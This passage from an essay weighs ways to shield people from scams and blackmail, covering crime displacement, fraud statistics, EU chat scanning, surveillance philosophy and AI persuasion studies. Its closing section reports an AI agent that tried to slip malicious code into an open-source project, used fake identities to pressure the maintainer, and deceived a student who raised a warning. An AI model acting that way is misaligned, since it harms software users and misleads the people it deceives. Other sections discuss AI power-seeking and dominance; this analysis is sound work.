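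In Mexico, the same device had a different effect because thieves could work out which cars had it. Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in some states but not others, and the list of models was public. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48 percent. But for every 100 thefts that the device prevented, there were 18 more thefts of the same models in states without LoJack. The net benefit was still large, but the owners who suffered these added thefts had no say in the matter.

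Hidden protection doesn't suit every threat. A binding refusal deters a blackmailer only if he knows about it, but knowing about it also gives him a reason to choose someone else. Similarly, publishing a full list of the organisations covered by Britain's planned ban on ransomware payments would give gangs more reason to attack private companies that may still pay.

#### Immobilisers in every new car

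Universal protection avoids the choice between visible and hidden protection, because offenders eventually have no unprotected target to move to. From October 1998, the European Union required every new passenger car to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) studied car theft in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 by comparing 24 models that made the device standard at different times, controlling for each car's age and model.

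Cars with immobilisers were 72 percent less likely to be stolen. Once these cars were on the market, older cars without immobilisers were 26 percent more likely to be stolen, though this estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtracted the increase from the decrease to get a net reduction of 46 percent. This calculation is rough because the net effect depends on how many cars of each kind are on the road. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the study, puts the net reduction at 40 percent. Fitting 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in total, prevented one theft.

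For some years, protecting newer cars shifted some of the harm to people with older ones. The problem shrank as they scrapped those cars. The same could happen with AI protectors if scammers concentrate on people whose phones are too old to run one. Supplying those people first would protect them and leave scammers fewer unprotected people to target.

At first, thieves could take a car with an immobiliser only by stealing the key or hauling the car away on a truck. After about ten years, they learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start it without the original key. Reprogramming took preparation and technical knowledge, so it was harder for occasional thieves than for professionals. American evidence also favors the device. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80 percent relative to a matched control group.

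An immobiliser also works without flagging anyone as a suspect, so it avoids errors like the 9,990 wrongly flagged transactions. Its equivalent of a false positive is stopping an owner who has lost her key from driving home.

### How scams moved in Britain

British fraud figures up to 2025 offer a rough test of displacement between kinds of scam. UK Finance divides scams in which the victim authorises the payment into two groups. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as her bank or her builder, and the scammer diverts the money. In "malicious payee" scams, the money goes where she intended, but the seller, lover or investment adviser is a fraud. Adding up the losses for each kind of scam gives these totals:

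| Year | Redirected payments (£m) | Dishonest payees (£m) | All authorised scams (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 583 |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 485 |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 460 |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 484 |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 576 |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses to redirection fell by about 145 million pounds, while losses to dishonest payees rose by about 138 million pounds. Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff, as in the fake bank case, fell from 137.3 million to 55.5 million pounds. This pattern is consistent with the limits of checking a payee's name, which can reveal a false bank employee but not a worthless investment.

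The timing casts some doubt on displacement, even though the fall and the rise are close enough in size to make it look almost complete. Both groups of scams declined from 2021 to 2022. The biggest rise in losses to dishonest payees, 113 million pounds, came in 2025, when losses to redirection fell by only 21 million. If the same criminals had simply changed methods, the fall and the rise should have been closer together.

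UK Finance also cautions that some of the losses in its 2025 figures began earlier, because it records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened. It doesn't think this delay explains the whole rise. It adds that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, so the tools that work against redirection are less useful there.

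Scams also grew faster in less protected payment channels. The number of international scam payments doubled in 2025, from 5,983 to 12,312, and their value rose by 40 percent to 69.6 million pounds. Scam payments between accounts at the same bank rose from 4,868 to 17,959. The consumer group Which? notes that the mandatory refund scheme covers neither kind of payment. Banks have less reason to check payments they don't have to refund, so scammers may have learned to ask for these payments. But about 83 percent of the total increase in losses came through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, which the scheme does cover.

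It is harder to tell whether scammers moved from the phone to the internet. Among cases with information about their origin, the share of losses that began with a call or text fell from 45 percent in 2022 to 28 percent in 2025. The online share also fell, from 36 to 32 percent, but the share of unknown origin rose from 4 to 24 percent, which is enough to hide a large shift in either direction.

Card fraud shows a change of tactics more clearly. Banks began asking customers to confirm many online purchases with a one-time code, and criminals responded by tricking people into revealing the codes. The protection reduced what each theft brought in, and criminals made up for it by stealing from more people. The average loss from a fraudulent remote purchase has fallen from 300 pounds to 132 over a decade, but the number of cases reached a record in 2025.

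### When someone else takes over

Restraint can displace harm too, because even if a protector keeps one perpetrator from acting, somebody else may take his place. Suppose the fake bank employee finds 40 victims a month. If the police jail him for a year and nobody replaces him, they spare 480 people. If his gang replaces him after half a month, they spare only 20.

A perpetrator who is stopped is likely to be replaced when the work pays whoever does it, newcomers can learn it quickly, and the rest of the operation survives. Large scam operations fit this description. A foreword to the UK Finance report describes criminal networks that run compounds staffed by trafficking victims. Arresting one of these workers may punish someone who had no choice, and it leaves the organisers free to force someone else to make the calls.

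British enforcement figures are consistent with the idea that new criminals replace those who are removed. In 2025, a bank-funded police unit disrupted 157 serious and organised criminals and, by UK Finance's count, prevented losses of 273 million pounds, up from 64.9 million the year before. Banks also disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. Yet losses to scams in which victims authorised the payment rose by 19 percent, and reported mule activity rose by 16 percent. Losses might have risen even more without this enforcement, so these figures can't show how many of the people removed were replaced.

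If a court keeps a violent man away from the former partner he wants to control, no stranger takes his place. A blackmailer with stolen files is usually irreplaceable too, because only he has them. Deleting his copies ends the threat unless he has already sold them to someone else. Restraint is therefore better suited to personal threats than to mass fraud, provided the protector has identified the right person.

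AI systems can be the easiest offenders to replace. If a company shuts down an agent that sends extortion letters but leaves the operator's account open, the operator can start an identical agent within seconds. Restraint works better against whatever is hard to replace, such as the operator, his access to capable models, or the bank accounts that receive the money.

Shielding potential victims can make it less attractive for a gang to replace a caller it loses. Suppose a caller makes 2,000 calls a month at an average profit of 35 dollars each, earning the gang 70,000 dollars. If finding and training a successor costs 5,000 dollars, the gang recovers that in about two days. Now suppose hidden protection cuts the share of people who pay from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, reducing the average profit per call to 1 dollar. A new caller then needs two and a half months to earn back the 5,000 dollars.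 If the police catch each caller after two months, the gang loses money on everyone it hires.

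## What a protector must watch, and the power this gives it

The police can arrest a gang's callers only if they know who is making the calls. If nobody has identified a caller who poses as a bank employee, a protector that wants to stop him would have to examine every call on his phone company's network, because he looks like any other customer until he starts lying. Once the police have his name, they can limit themselves to his calls, though they will also overhear his private conversations with family.

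Some shields need almost no information. A password manager compares web addresses, and a bank that confirms a payee's name uses records that banks already hold. A lawyer who improves the woman's fallback option learns only what she decides to tell him. But an assistant that judges whether callers are lying has to hear her calls, and one that looks for threats in her mail also reads what her sister writes about her divorce. The woman can agree to this, but her sister hasn't and may not know about it.

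| Measure | What the protector has to know | Whose information it is |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting her files | Nothing about what anyone says | The woman's |
| Confirming a payee's name | A name and an account number | The woman's and the payee's |
| Finding her a lawyer or a safe address | What she chooses to tell | The woman's |
| Judging messages for lies or threats | The full text of her correspondence | Hers and that of everyone who writes to her |
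| Refusing to write an extortion letter | The request | That of everyone who uses the AI model |
| Monitoring a named man | His messages or his location | His and his contacts' |
| Finding an unknown blackmailer | Every message on the service | Everyone's |

A protector therefore has to watch more if it must judge what people say, and less if it already knows whom to watch. These two factors matter more than whether it shields potential victims or restrains would-be perpetrators.

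### Three places to look for the blackmail letter

Suppose the man sends his demand for $2,000 through a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only his device and the recipient's can read it. A protector could look for the demand on his phone, at the company that runs the app, or only in the accounts of people already suspected.

Software on a blackmailer's phone could read his letter before the messaging app encrypts it. Since nobody knows he is a blackmailer, the same software has to be on everyone's phone, where it serves the interests of someone other than the phone's owner. Whoever controls the list of things it looks for could add plans for a protest as easily as ransom demands. A criminal who broke into the software's update system could read messages that encryption would otherwise have protected. The blackmailer could avoid the software by buying an old phone that doesn't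 run it.

The same program on the woman's phone is much less troubling if she installed it herself and it reports only to her. It reads the letter only after she has received it and could read it herself. That makes the program a shield, though her correspondents still lose some privacy.

The company can scan messages without installing software on anyone's phone, so the man has nothing to remove. But to read the messages, the company would have to give up end-to-end encryption for all its customers. That encryption also protects the woman's photographs from future thieves. In the fake-bank version, her phone company would have to listen to conversations.

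Monitoring named offenders begins with a complaint. The woman shows the letter to the police, and a judge allows them to watch the man's accounts. The monitoring comes too late to stop his first letter, and it fails if nobody can trace him. It may still stop him from sending the files to her employer or writing to his next victim.

| | Scanning on every device | Scanning by the company | Monitoring named offenders |
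|---|---|---|---|
| Whose messages it reads before anyone complains | Everyone's | Everyone's | Nobody's |
| Can it stop his first letter? | Yes, if it recognises the letter | Yes, if the company can read it | No |
| How he can avoid it | Use a phone without the software | Use an encrypted app | Use an account that nobody links to him |
| What happens to other people's encryption | The software reads messages before it applies | The company gives it up | Nothing |

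False alarms make universal scanning more intrusive than it sounds. Suppose a service carries five billion messages a day, of which 500 are blackmail letters. A filter that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000 would flag 450 blackmail letters and about 500,000 innocent messages. If a person checks each flag before the company acts, fewer people will be wrongly accused, but strangers will read about half a million innocent messages a day. These will often be the most sensitive ones, because the filter picks out messages about money, secrets and threats.

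### Europe's dispute over scanning

The European Union has argued over these designs since 2022, though to find child sexual abuse rather than blackmail. The European Commission's proposal, known as Chat Control, would have let authorities order a company to scan its users' messages, including encrypted ones, for abuse images and signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* describes the safeguards. A court or an independent administrative authority would have issued each order, and both companies and users could have appealed. Orders would have lasted at most 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming.

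The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to keep end-to-end encrypted messages out of these orders. The member states considered scanning on users' devices with their consent, but couldn't agree on it. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory orders. Mondaq attributes the deadlock to persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology.

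In the meantime, companies could scan chats voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. In March 2026, Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending the exemption, and it lapsed on 3 April. In July, more members voted to reject its revival than to accept it, but rejection required 360 votes and fell short, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains. The exemption came back with new restrictions, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the extension on 23 July.

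Services such as Gmail, Outlook and Instagram may now scan unencrypted messages again, but the exemption no longer allows scanning on the device before encryption, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. Kosmo reports that the text excludes any content that has been, is being or will be end-to-end encrypted, so a message awaiting encryption on the sender's phone is also excluded.

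The two outlets disagree about human review. Bluewin reports that a person must confirm every suspected case before a company passes it to the authorities. Kosmo calls that too sweeping, because the explicit duty applies mainly to possible grooming and to images not previously identified as abuse. A blackmail letter would be closer to grooming, since software has to interpret new text. The woman's stolen photographs are more like known images, because once she has supplied copies, a website can compare uploads with them without interpreting any text.

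Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At the end of November, they had not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve searches aimed at specific people. In June, Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) had described the central dispute as whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan those under suspicion.

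### The argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to accept universal monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

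In such a world, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or to see what happens. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million of eight billion people is 8,000. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 cities could still be lost. The police would have to stop about 99.99 percent to keep the expected number of lost cities below one.

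Preventing ordinary threats and fraud doesn't require this reliability, because a scammer gives up once his calls stop making money, whereas someone who wants to destroy a city regardless of the consequences for himself will keep trying until somebody stops him.

Bostrom imagines near-perfect policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the systems flag something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can ask the wearer to explain, send a drone, or call the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He adds that it might pay for itself by nearly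 eliminating many ordinary crimes.

His argument requires preparations to be visible early enough for someone to intervene, and distinguishable from things people should be free to do. It also requires that no affordable way of shielding people exists, since Bostrom says the period of danger ends when people can cheaply prevent unacceptable damage. The argument is stronger for restraining individuals than for restraining governments. Bostrom thinks stronger control over citizens could make conflicts between states worse, because such control has historically helped states wage bloody wars.

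*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their number determines how reliable prevention must be. If there were only 80 in the world, catching 99 percent would leave less than one. But the problem remains if a single person could kill billions with a virus, which is another of Bostrom's examples.

Bostrom doubts that governments would build such a system in time if they waited for a black ball to appear, because they lived for decades with an obvious risk of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that governments might panic after losing a few cities, and the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

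Bostrom offers no overall verdict on surveillance. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes him as saying the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He accepts that such surveillance could help a despot put down rebellions, let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone duller and more careful. He also limits his argument to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

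Most people condemn blackmail and fraud, but these crimes don't meet his other conditions. A single blackmail letter doesn't devastate a civilisation, most perpetrators respond to incentives, and many defences are cheap. A threat to release a deadly virus unless a government pays comes closer to meeting the conditions. But a microphone installed to catch whoever made that threat would also record the man demanding 2,000 dollars, a union planning a strike, and a wife telling her friend that she wants to leave. Limiting the system to preventing mass murder would require rules about how officials use the recordings, and changing those rules would be easier than building the system was.

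### When the abuser controls the shield

Having the woman's assistant on her own phone doesn't necessarily make it safer than a government's microphones, because in many homes someone else controls the phone. Hutchings, who directs the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, points out in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that computer security keeps unauthorised people out and gives access to whoever holds the account. Hutchings argues that this fails when a violent partner pays the bill, knows the password and administers the devices. Without breaking into anything, he can use features that are working as designed to listen through the smart speaker, watch the doorbell camera and look up where her phone is.

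People attach location trackers to keys or luggage to find them again, but a man can also hide one in his partner's bag or car. The technology is much like the ankle tag a court might order him to wear, except that here he is using it to track her. Manufacturers added ways to detect unwanted tracking, but according to Hutchings the early versions were weak. The woman had to know which kind of tracker he might be using and download the matching app. Many of these apps searched only when she started a scan, so she had to repeat it in different places to learn whether an unknown device was still nearby.

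Manufacturers have since improved these features, but a warning on her phone may do little good if he controls it. Hutchings says privacy notices and permission requests mean almost nothing in that case. The seller of a tracker doesn't protect her either, because the seller checks the buyer's credit card but not whether the person he will track has agreed.

An AI protector could give an abusive man even more control over his partner. If he administers the assistant that screens her calls, he can tell it to treat a women's shelter as a scam. If it summarises threatening messages for the account holder, and he is the account holder, he gets a summary of what she tells her sister about him. A waiting period that protects her savings from scammers also lets him control her if his approval can end it.

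Caring for someone and controlling them can look identical in the data, so better detection doesn't solve this. A father who checks that his daughter has reached school and a husband who spies on his wife both open a map and look at a moving dot. Hutchings concludes that a company can't remove the abuse without breaking the feature. Software that listened to the household might pick up some differences, but only by recording even more of the wife's life on devices her husband may control.

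Hutchings wants designers to assume that the administrator may be hostile, turn on privacy protections by default, and make secret monitoring difficult. For a protector, this could mean asking each adult in a household separately for consent, asking again from time to time, and giving each a private channel that the account holder can't open. It should also let a woman who leaves an abusive partner remove him from all shared accounts and devices at once. He now keeps his permissions unless she revokes them, and a car, a pair of earbuds or an old account can reveal her new address.

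These protections can also do harm. A private channel lets a man who is sending his savings to a scammer hide this from his worried daughter. If a violent partner discovers that the woman is hiding something or looking for help, he may attack her. Hutchings and a colleague found that many "quick exit" buttons, which are meant to hide a support website quickly, made it trivial for an abuser to see which site a victim had visited. A protector that promises secrecy it can't deliver may therefore leave her worse off than one that promises nothing. Hutchings also warns that technical fixes alone are like smoke detectors in a building with no fire exits.

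### Stopping people and shaping what they believe

An AI protector that millions of people rely on could have power over all of them similar in kind to the power a violent husband has over one household.

An AI that can restrain anyone who sends a blackmail letter can also restrain anyone else. A filter that blocks ransom demands can block calls for a strike, and a company that can close a scammer's accounts everywhere can do the same to a journalist. People usually notice this power when someone uses it against them, because a message doesn't arrive or a payment fails.

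A shield that judges what people say has a less noticeable power to decide which calls reach the woman and which claims come with a warning. If it began to mark calls from its maker's competitors as possible scams, she would ignore those calls and think the shield had done its job. The game-show experiments showed that early warnings influence people most, so a warning would be most effective early on, whether it protected her or misled her.

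Encryption and payee checks give a protector little of either power, because they don't require it to judge what anyone says. A company could still abuse them, for instance by locking the woman out of her own files, but she would soon find out.

#### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a well-meaning AI could dominate us. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, the computers might decide to keep us as pets. A dog with a kind owner may run all over the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. On Pettit's account of freedom, an AI that could interfere with us whenever it liked would dominate us even if it never interfered.

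Sparrow argues that such an AI would be a dictator even if it acted only in our interests, and that power is compatible with freedom only when people can challenge its use and resist it. Sparrow sees some merit in the proposal that the AI ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, but points out that a government listens to its citizens because they can ultimately overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, expect that it could defeat an attempt to overthrow it.

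A more ambitious reply is that the AI's builders could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks people still wouldn't be free, because the AI could harm them if it did want to. In his view, they would be free only if the AI were unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and warns that if the AI's idea of our interests were permanently fixed, it might come to differ from ours.

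Sparrow also expects people to behave like pets. Pettit's "eyeball test" for a free society is whether citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew that an AI could decide whether they survived would try to please it. Sparrow concludes that if research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all, though he allows that becoming an AI's pet might sometimes be worth accepting.

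This argument assumes an AI that nobody can stop. It applies to the Sysop Scenario, in which one AI underlies all the matter in the Solar System, but not to a call screener that the woman can delete. It partly applies to protectors between these extremes. If every bank relied on the same fraud detector, any government would find it hard to switch off, even though the detector could not resist.

#### Does power corrupt only people?

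Yudkowsky's case for letting a benevolent AI seek power assumed that power corrupts only humans. To explain the human tendency, he imagines four people in a prehistoric tribe who want to be chief and would do the job equally well. One admits that she wants the privileges. Another honestly promises to do as well as anybody else. A third promises to do far better, but some of the tribe can tell he is lying. The fourth makes the same promise and believes it, so she wins the most support. Over many generations, evolution favors people who seek power for themselves while believing that they seek it for everyone.

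According to Yudkowsky, an AI without this history would be no more likely to slant its beliefs in its own favor than in favor of a tadpole in a puddle, though a fault might more easily attach to something inside the AI than to a tadpole. To recreate the human bias, developers would need to make AI systems compete, let them lie, and give others some outward sign of what the systems really believed. Yudkowsky thought this couldn't happen by accident.

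His assumption looks less secure for language models, which developers train on human writing. That writing is full of people justifying their own power, and a model that learns to imitate it could pick up the same habit. Training that rewards answers people find convincing may also recreate part of the competition in Yudkowsky's story. This doesn't show that such models seek power, but developers can no longer rule it out just because evolution didn't shape them.

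Even if Yudkowsky is right, he hasn't answered Sparrow. He gives a reason to expect that an AI would use its power well, but Sparrow objects to its having that power, which would make it a master even if it were incorruptible.

#### Relying on other people's goodwill

Sparrow's standard may be too strict, because people can't meet it either. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two can. If one wants to attack him and the other two refuse, his safety depends on their goodwill. If all three are kind, he is safer, but he still depends on their goodwill.

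Simpson's more realistic example is a young Dalit, a man from the lowest group in India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. Even if all the villagers have sincerely given up their prejudice, only their consciences stop them from attacking him together, so by Pettit's standard he isn't free. Nobody else would be free either, since everybody lives among people who could combine against them. Simpson concludes that the standard is wrong, that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, and that laws alone can't replace that virtue.

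If so, relying on an AI's good character isn't automatically a loss of freedom, and Yudkowsky's claim about corruption matters again. But depending on one powerful agent is riskier than depending on several who would have to act together. Suppose each of Simpson's three masters has a 10 percent chance of turning cruel, independently of the others. The chance that at least two turn cruel is 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single master strong enough to act alone. Three copies of the same AI would offer little of this protection, because whatever corrupted one would probably corrupt all three.

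Simpson suggests that machines might someday provide protection that doesn't depend on anyone's will, since something without intentions can't decide to withdraw it. Encryption already comes close, because a correctly encrypted file stays unreadable even if somebody changes their mind. An AI that weighs evidence and decides whom to stop is much more like a villager. Even encryption depends on the company that updates the software, so the woman is safer if that company can't change it secretly.

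### Checks on the protector

Competition between protectors is one way to limit their power. Yudkowsky quotes a remark by Michael Butler, based on Robert Axelrod's research, that cooperation lasts only when the parties are roughly equal. Yudkowsky doubted that many independent superintelligences would remain peaceful, but competition between ordinary assistants carries much less risk. If the woman's assistant starts hiding calls from its maker's rivals, she can switch to another, provided she finds out and can take her settings with her.

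Competition works less well for restraint, because a blackmailer who can choose which system restrains him will choose the most permissive one. A government could instead require several independent systems to agree before blocking a message. That would make it harder for one company to abuse its position, but every system would need to read the message, so it could leak from more places. If the companies share a list of banned people, someone on it can't escape the ban by switching companies.

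An assistant that belongs to its user removes a different danger, that the protector also serves someone else's interests. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes such an assistant for website consent requests. It learns how much its user cares about privacy, handles routine requests on its own, and asks the user when it is unsure or the stakes are high. The user can read the reasons for each decision, see the passage in the website's privacy policy that it relied on, and overrule it. If even the minimum consent would expose too much, the assistant suggests a different site.

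The same design could protect the woman from fraud. It could let her dentist's calls through without asking her and consult her about a caller who asks for secrecy. But Freiberger acknowledges that the assistant would collect sensitive information about its user's habits and worries. He wants it to keep that information on the user's device and to retain only general preferences, not a detailed history. He also warns that companies could influence the assistant to serve their interests, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when it makes a mistake. His paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether people would read the reasons or overrule bad decisions.

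Ownership doesn't help much if the wrong person is the owner. Freiberger's assistant obeys its user, and Hutchings' work shows why that user must be the person being protected, not whoever bought the phone. Freiberger also considers cooperatives in which people pool their data to protect themselves together. These could bargain with large companies, but members would have to decide whose tolerance for risk to follow when they disagree.

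Appeals work best against restraint that people can see. A man whose account the bank closes knows what happened and has reason to complain. If the woman's assistant hides an honest call, she doesn't know there is anything to appeal against, and the caller may think she is ignoring him. The assistant should therefore keep a list of everything it has hidden, and tell honest-looking callers how to ask for another look. Because this would also help some scammers, it could do so without revealing what raised its suspicion. People whom the police monitor secretly can't object at the time either, so a judge should approve the monitoring beforehand and someone should tell them afterwards, once it is safe to do so.

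Audits can find problems that no single user would notice, but they find widespread bias much more easily than abuse of a few people. Suppose an auditor examines how a protector treated 3,000 randomly chosen users out of a million. If the protector mistreated one user in every thousand, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it mistreated only one journalist, the chance of including her is 0.3 percent. The journalist needs a record of what the protector did to her, kept where the protector's operator can't alter it, so that she can bring it to the auditor.

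Audits also require access to private messages or records about them, which makes auditors another group to watch. In Bostrom's imagined system, software and people supervise the officers who view the recordings, but he doesn't explain who supervises the supervisors. Users can ease this problem by choosing which of their messages an auditor may see, though the auditor would then miss abuses the users hadn't noticed.

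By Sparrow's standard, none of these checks counts unless people can stop the protector when a decision goes against it. A court can order a bank to switch off its fraud detector, but the order has little effect if the bank can't process payments without the detector. Banks could make such an order workable by regularly practising without the detector and keeping simple safeguards, such as payee checks and waiting periods, that still work when it is off.

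## How each method fares against a stronger adversary

The simple safeguards a bank should keep for days when its fraud detector is off may also be its best protection against scammers who have better AI than it does. A lie detector has to improve as scammers get better at lying, but a payee check only compares two names, so the result is the same whether the caller is a nervous beginner or a system trained on a million calls.

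An adversary can be stronger than its targets and their protector in different ways. It may be more persuasive, so that both the woman and her daughter believe its story. It may be better at breaking into systems, and so find more to threaten her with. It may be better at committing itself to carry out a threat, so she can't hope it is bluffing. Or it may run many copies of itself and call a million people in an afternoon. An adversary may have only one of these strengths, such as a gang that can run many copies of an ordinary chatbot or a con artist who is unusually persuasive.

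### Which shields survive a gap in ability

Some shields, such as spotting a lie or judging whether a blackmailer is bluffing, work only if the target or her protector out-thinks the adversary. Davidson's plan to discover manipulation techniques in advance has the same weakness, because a much cleverer persuader may use techniques that researchers had not found.

Other shields, such as authentication, encryption and telling an employer about the files before a blackmailer can, don't depend on outwitting the adversary. The difference matters when the adversary knows exactly how a shield works. A lie detector becomes much less effective because a liar can rehearse against it until he passes, while good encryption stays just as secure because only its key has to be secret.

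| Shield | Must it out-think the adversary? | What a much stronger adversary could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a caller is lying | Yes | Tell a lie the detector doesn't recognise |
| Advice that a blackmailer is bluffing | Yes | Conceal whether he has the files |
| Signed calls and payee checks | No | Talk the target into ignoring a mismatch |
| Encrypted files | No | Break into her phone while the files are open |
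| Telling family and employer first | No | Find something else to threaten |
| Spending limit that nobody can lift quickly | No | Keep up the deception until the limit lifts |

Removing the harm also works against an adversary that is better at committing to its threats. In the threat game, the blackmailer carried out half of his threats, so a target facing a harm of 100 would pay up to 50. If he had software that was certain to publish the files unless she paid, she would pay up to 100. Each threat costs him 5 to make, so the protector would have to cut the harm to 5, rather than 10, to make the threat unprofitable. If he also ran so many copies that each threat cost him only 0.1, the harm would have to fall to 0.1. Partial measures fail against such an adversary, but encryption that leaves him nothing to publish works as well as before.

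Binding refusal is less secure, because it depends on who commits first. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online summary of Schelling's book, includes his example of a driver who parks across a road, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. To clear the road with a threat, the other driver has to make a collision unavoidable unless the parked car moves, which is harder. An adversary that is very good at binding itself could do this, perhaps before the target has committed.

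A stronger adversary might instead rely on a reputation for carrying out its threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that the signal this sends will hurt most threateners on balance, partly because others become less willing to cooperate with them. But an anonymous system that only wants ransom money has few partners to lose.

#### How an adversary gets around them

Someone can usually switch a shield off, and a persuasive adversary will try to talk that person into it. Suppose a scammer can persuade 30 percent of people to lift a protection. If the intended victim's daughter must also agree, and she judges independently, he succeeds 9 percent of the time. A scammer who can persuade 90 percent of people would still succeed 81 percent of the time. A second approver therefore helps a lot against a mediocre persuader but very little against a brilliant one. A waiting period that neither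 the victim nor her daughter can shorten works better, though it also delays honest payments.

The adversary may not need to deceive the woman herself. If it persuades her bank's support staff to reset her password, her caution makes no difference. An adversary that is good at breaking systems can look for a flaw in her phone instead of attacking the encryption. It can also choose a harm that her protector hasn't removed. Encryption protects her photographs, but it doesn't protect her body, her children or the power supply to her house.

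### AI that persuades better than experts

AI systems already have an advantage in persuasion, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

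| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. Their coaching was eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

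The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds.

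This suggests a crude shield that doesn't have to outthink anyone. A messaging app could limit how much a stranger may write per minute, regardless of content. That would reduce the AI to the level of an expert human, but an expert human scammer could still deceive the woman. The limit also wouldn't stop the AI from holding thousands of these slower conversations at once.

The results are worse for shields that rely on the target's own judgement. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (correlation 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the AI. This supports restraint, but a fraudster who deploys an AI won't want it to be accurate.

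In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the share donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI increased it by 21.3. A pound is far less than someone's savings, and the cause was genuine, so we can't infer from this experiment how many people such an AI could defraud.

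Persuasion also faded. When participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps a target who can delay her decision. But the follow-up doesn't show how much the effect fades in one day, the period that matters for a payment hold. A scammer can also phone again the next day.

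The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so other people might respond differently, and an AI may have less advantage over persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The AI also has to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication systems limit who can contact whom, so a shield that checks identities can work even if nobody could out-argue the AI once it made contact.

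### An AI agent and a suspicious student

*Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a real attempt at deception during a cybersecurity test the month before. An AI agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

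A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the code and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries a Reuters report, says two accounts run by the agent then publicly contradicted him. Demir thought they were people and began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked with another AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and stood by his warning.

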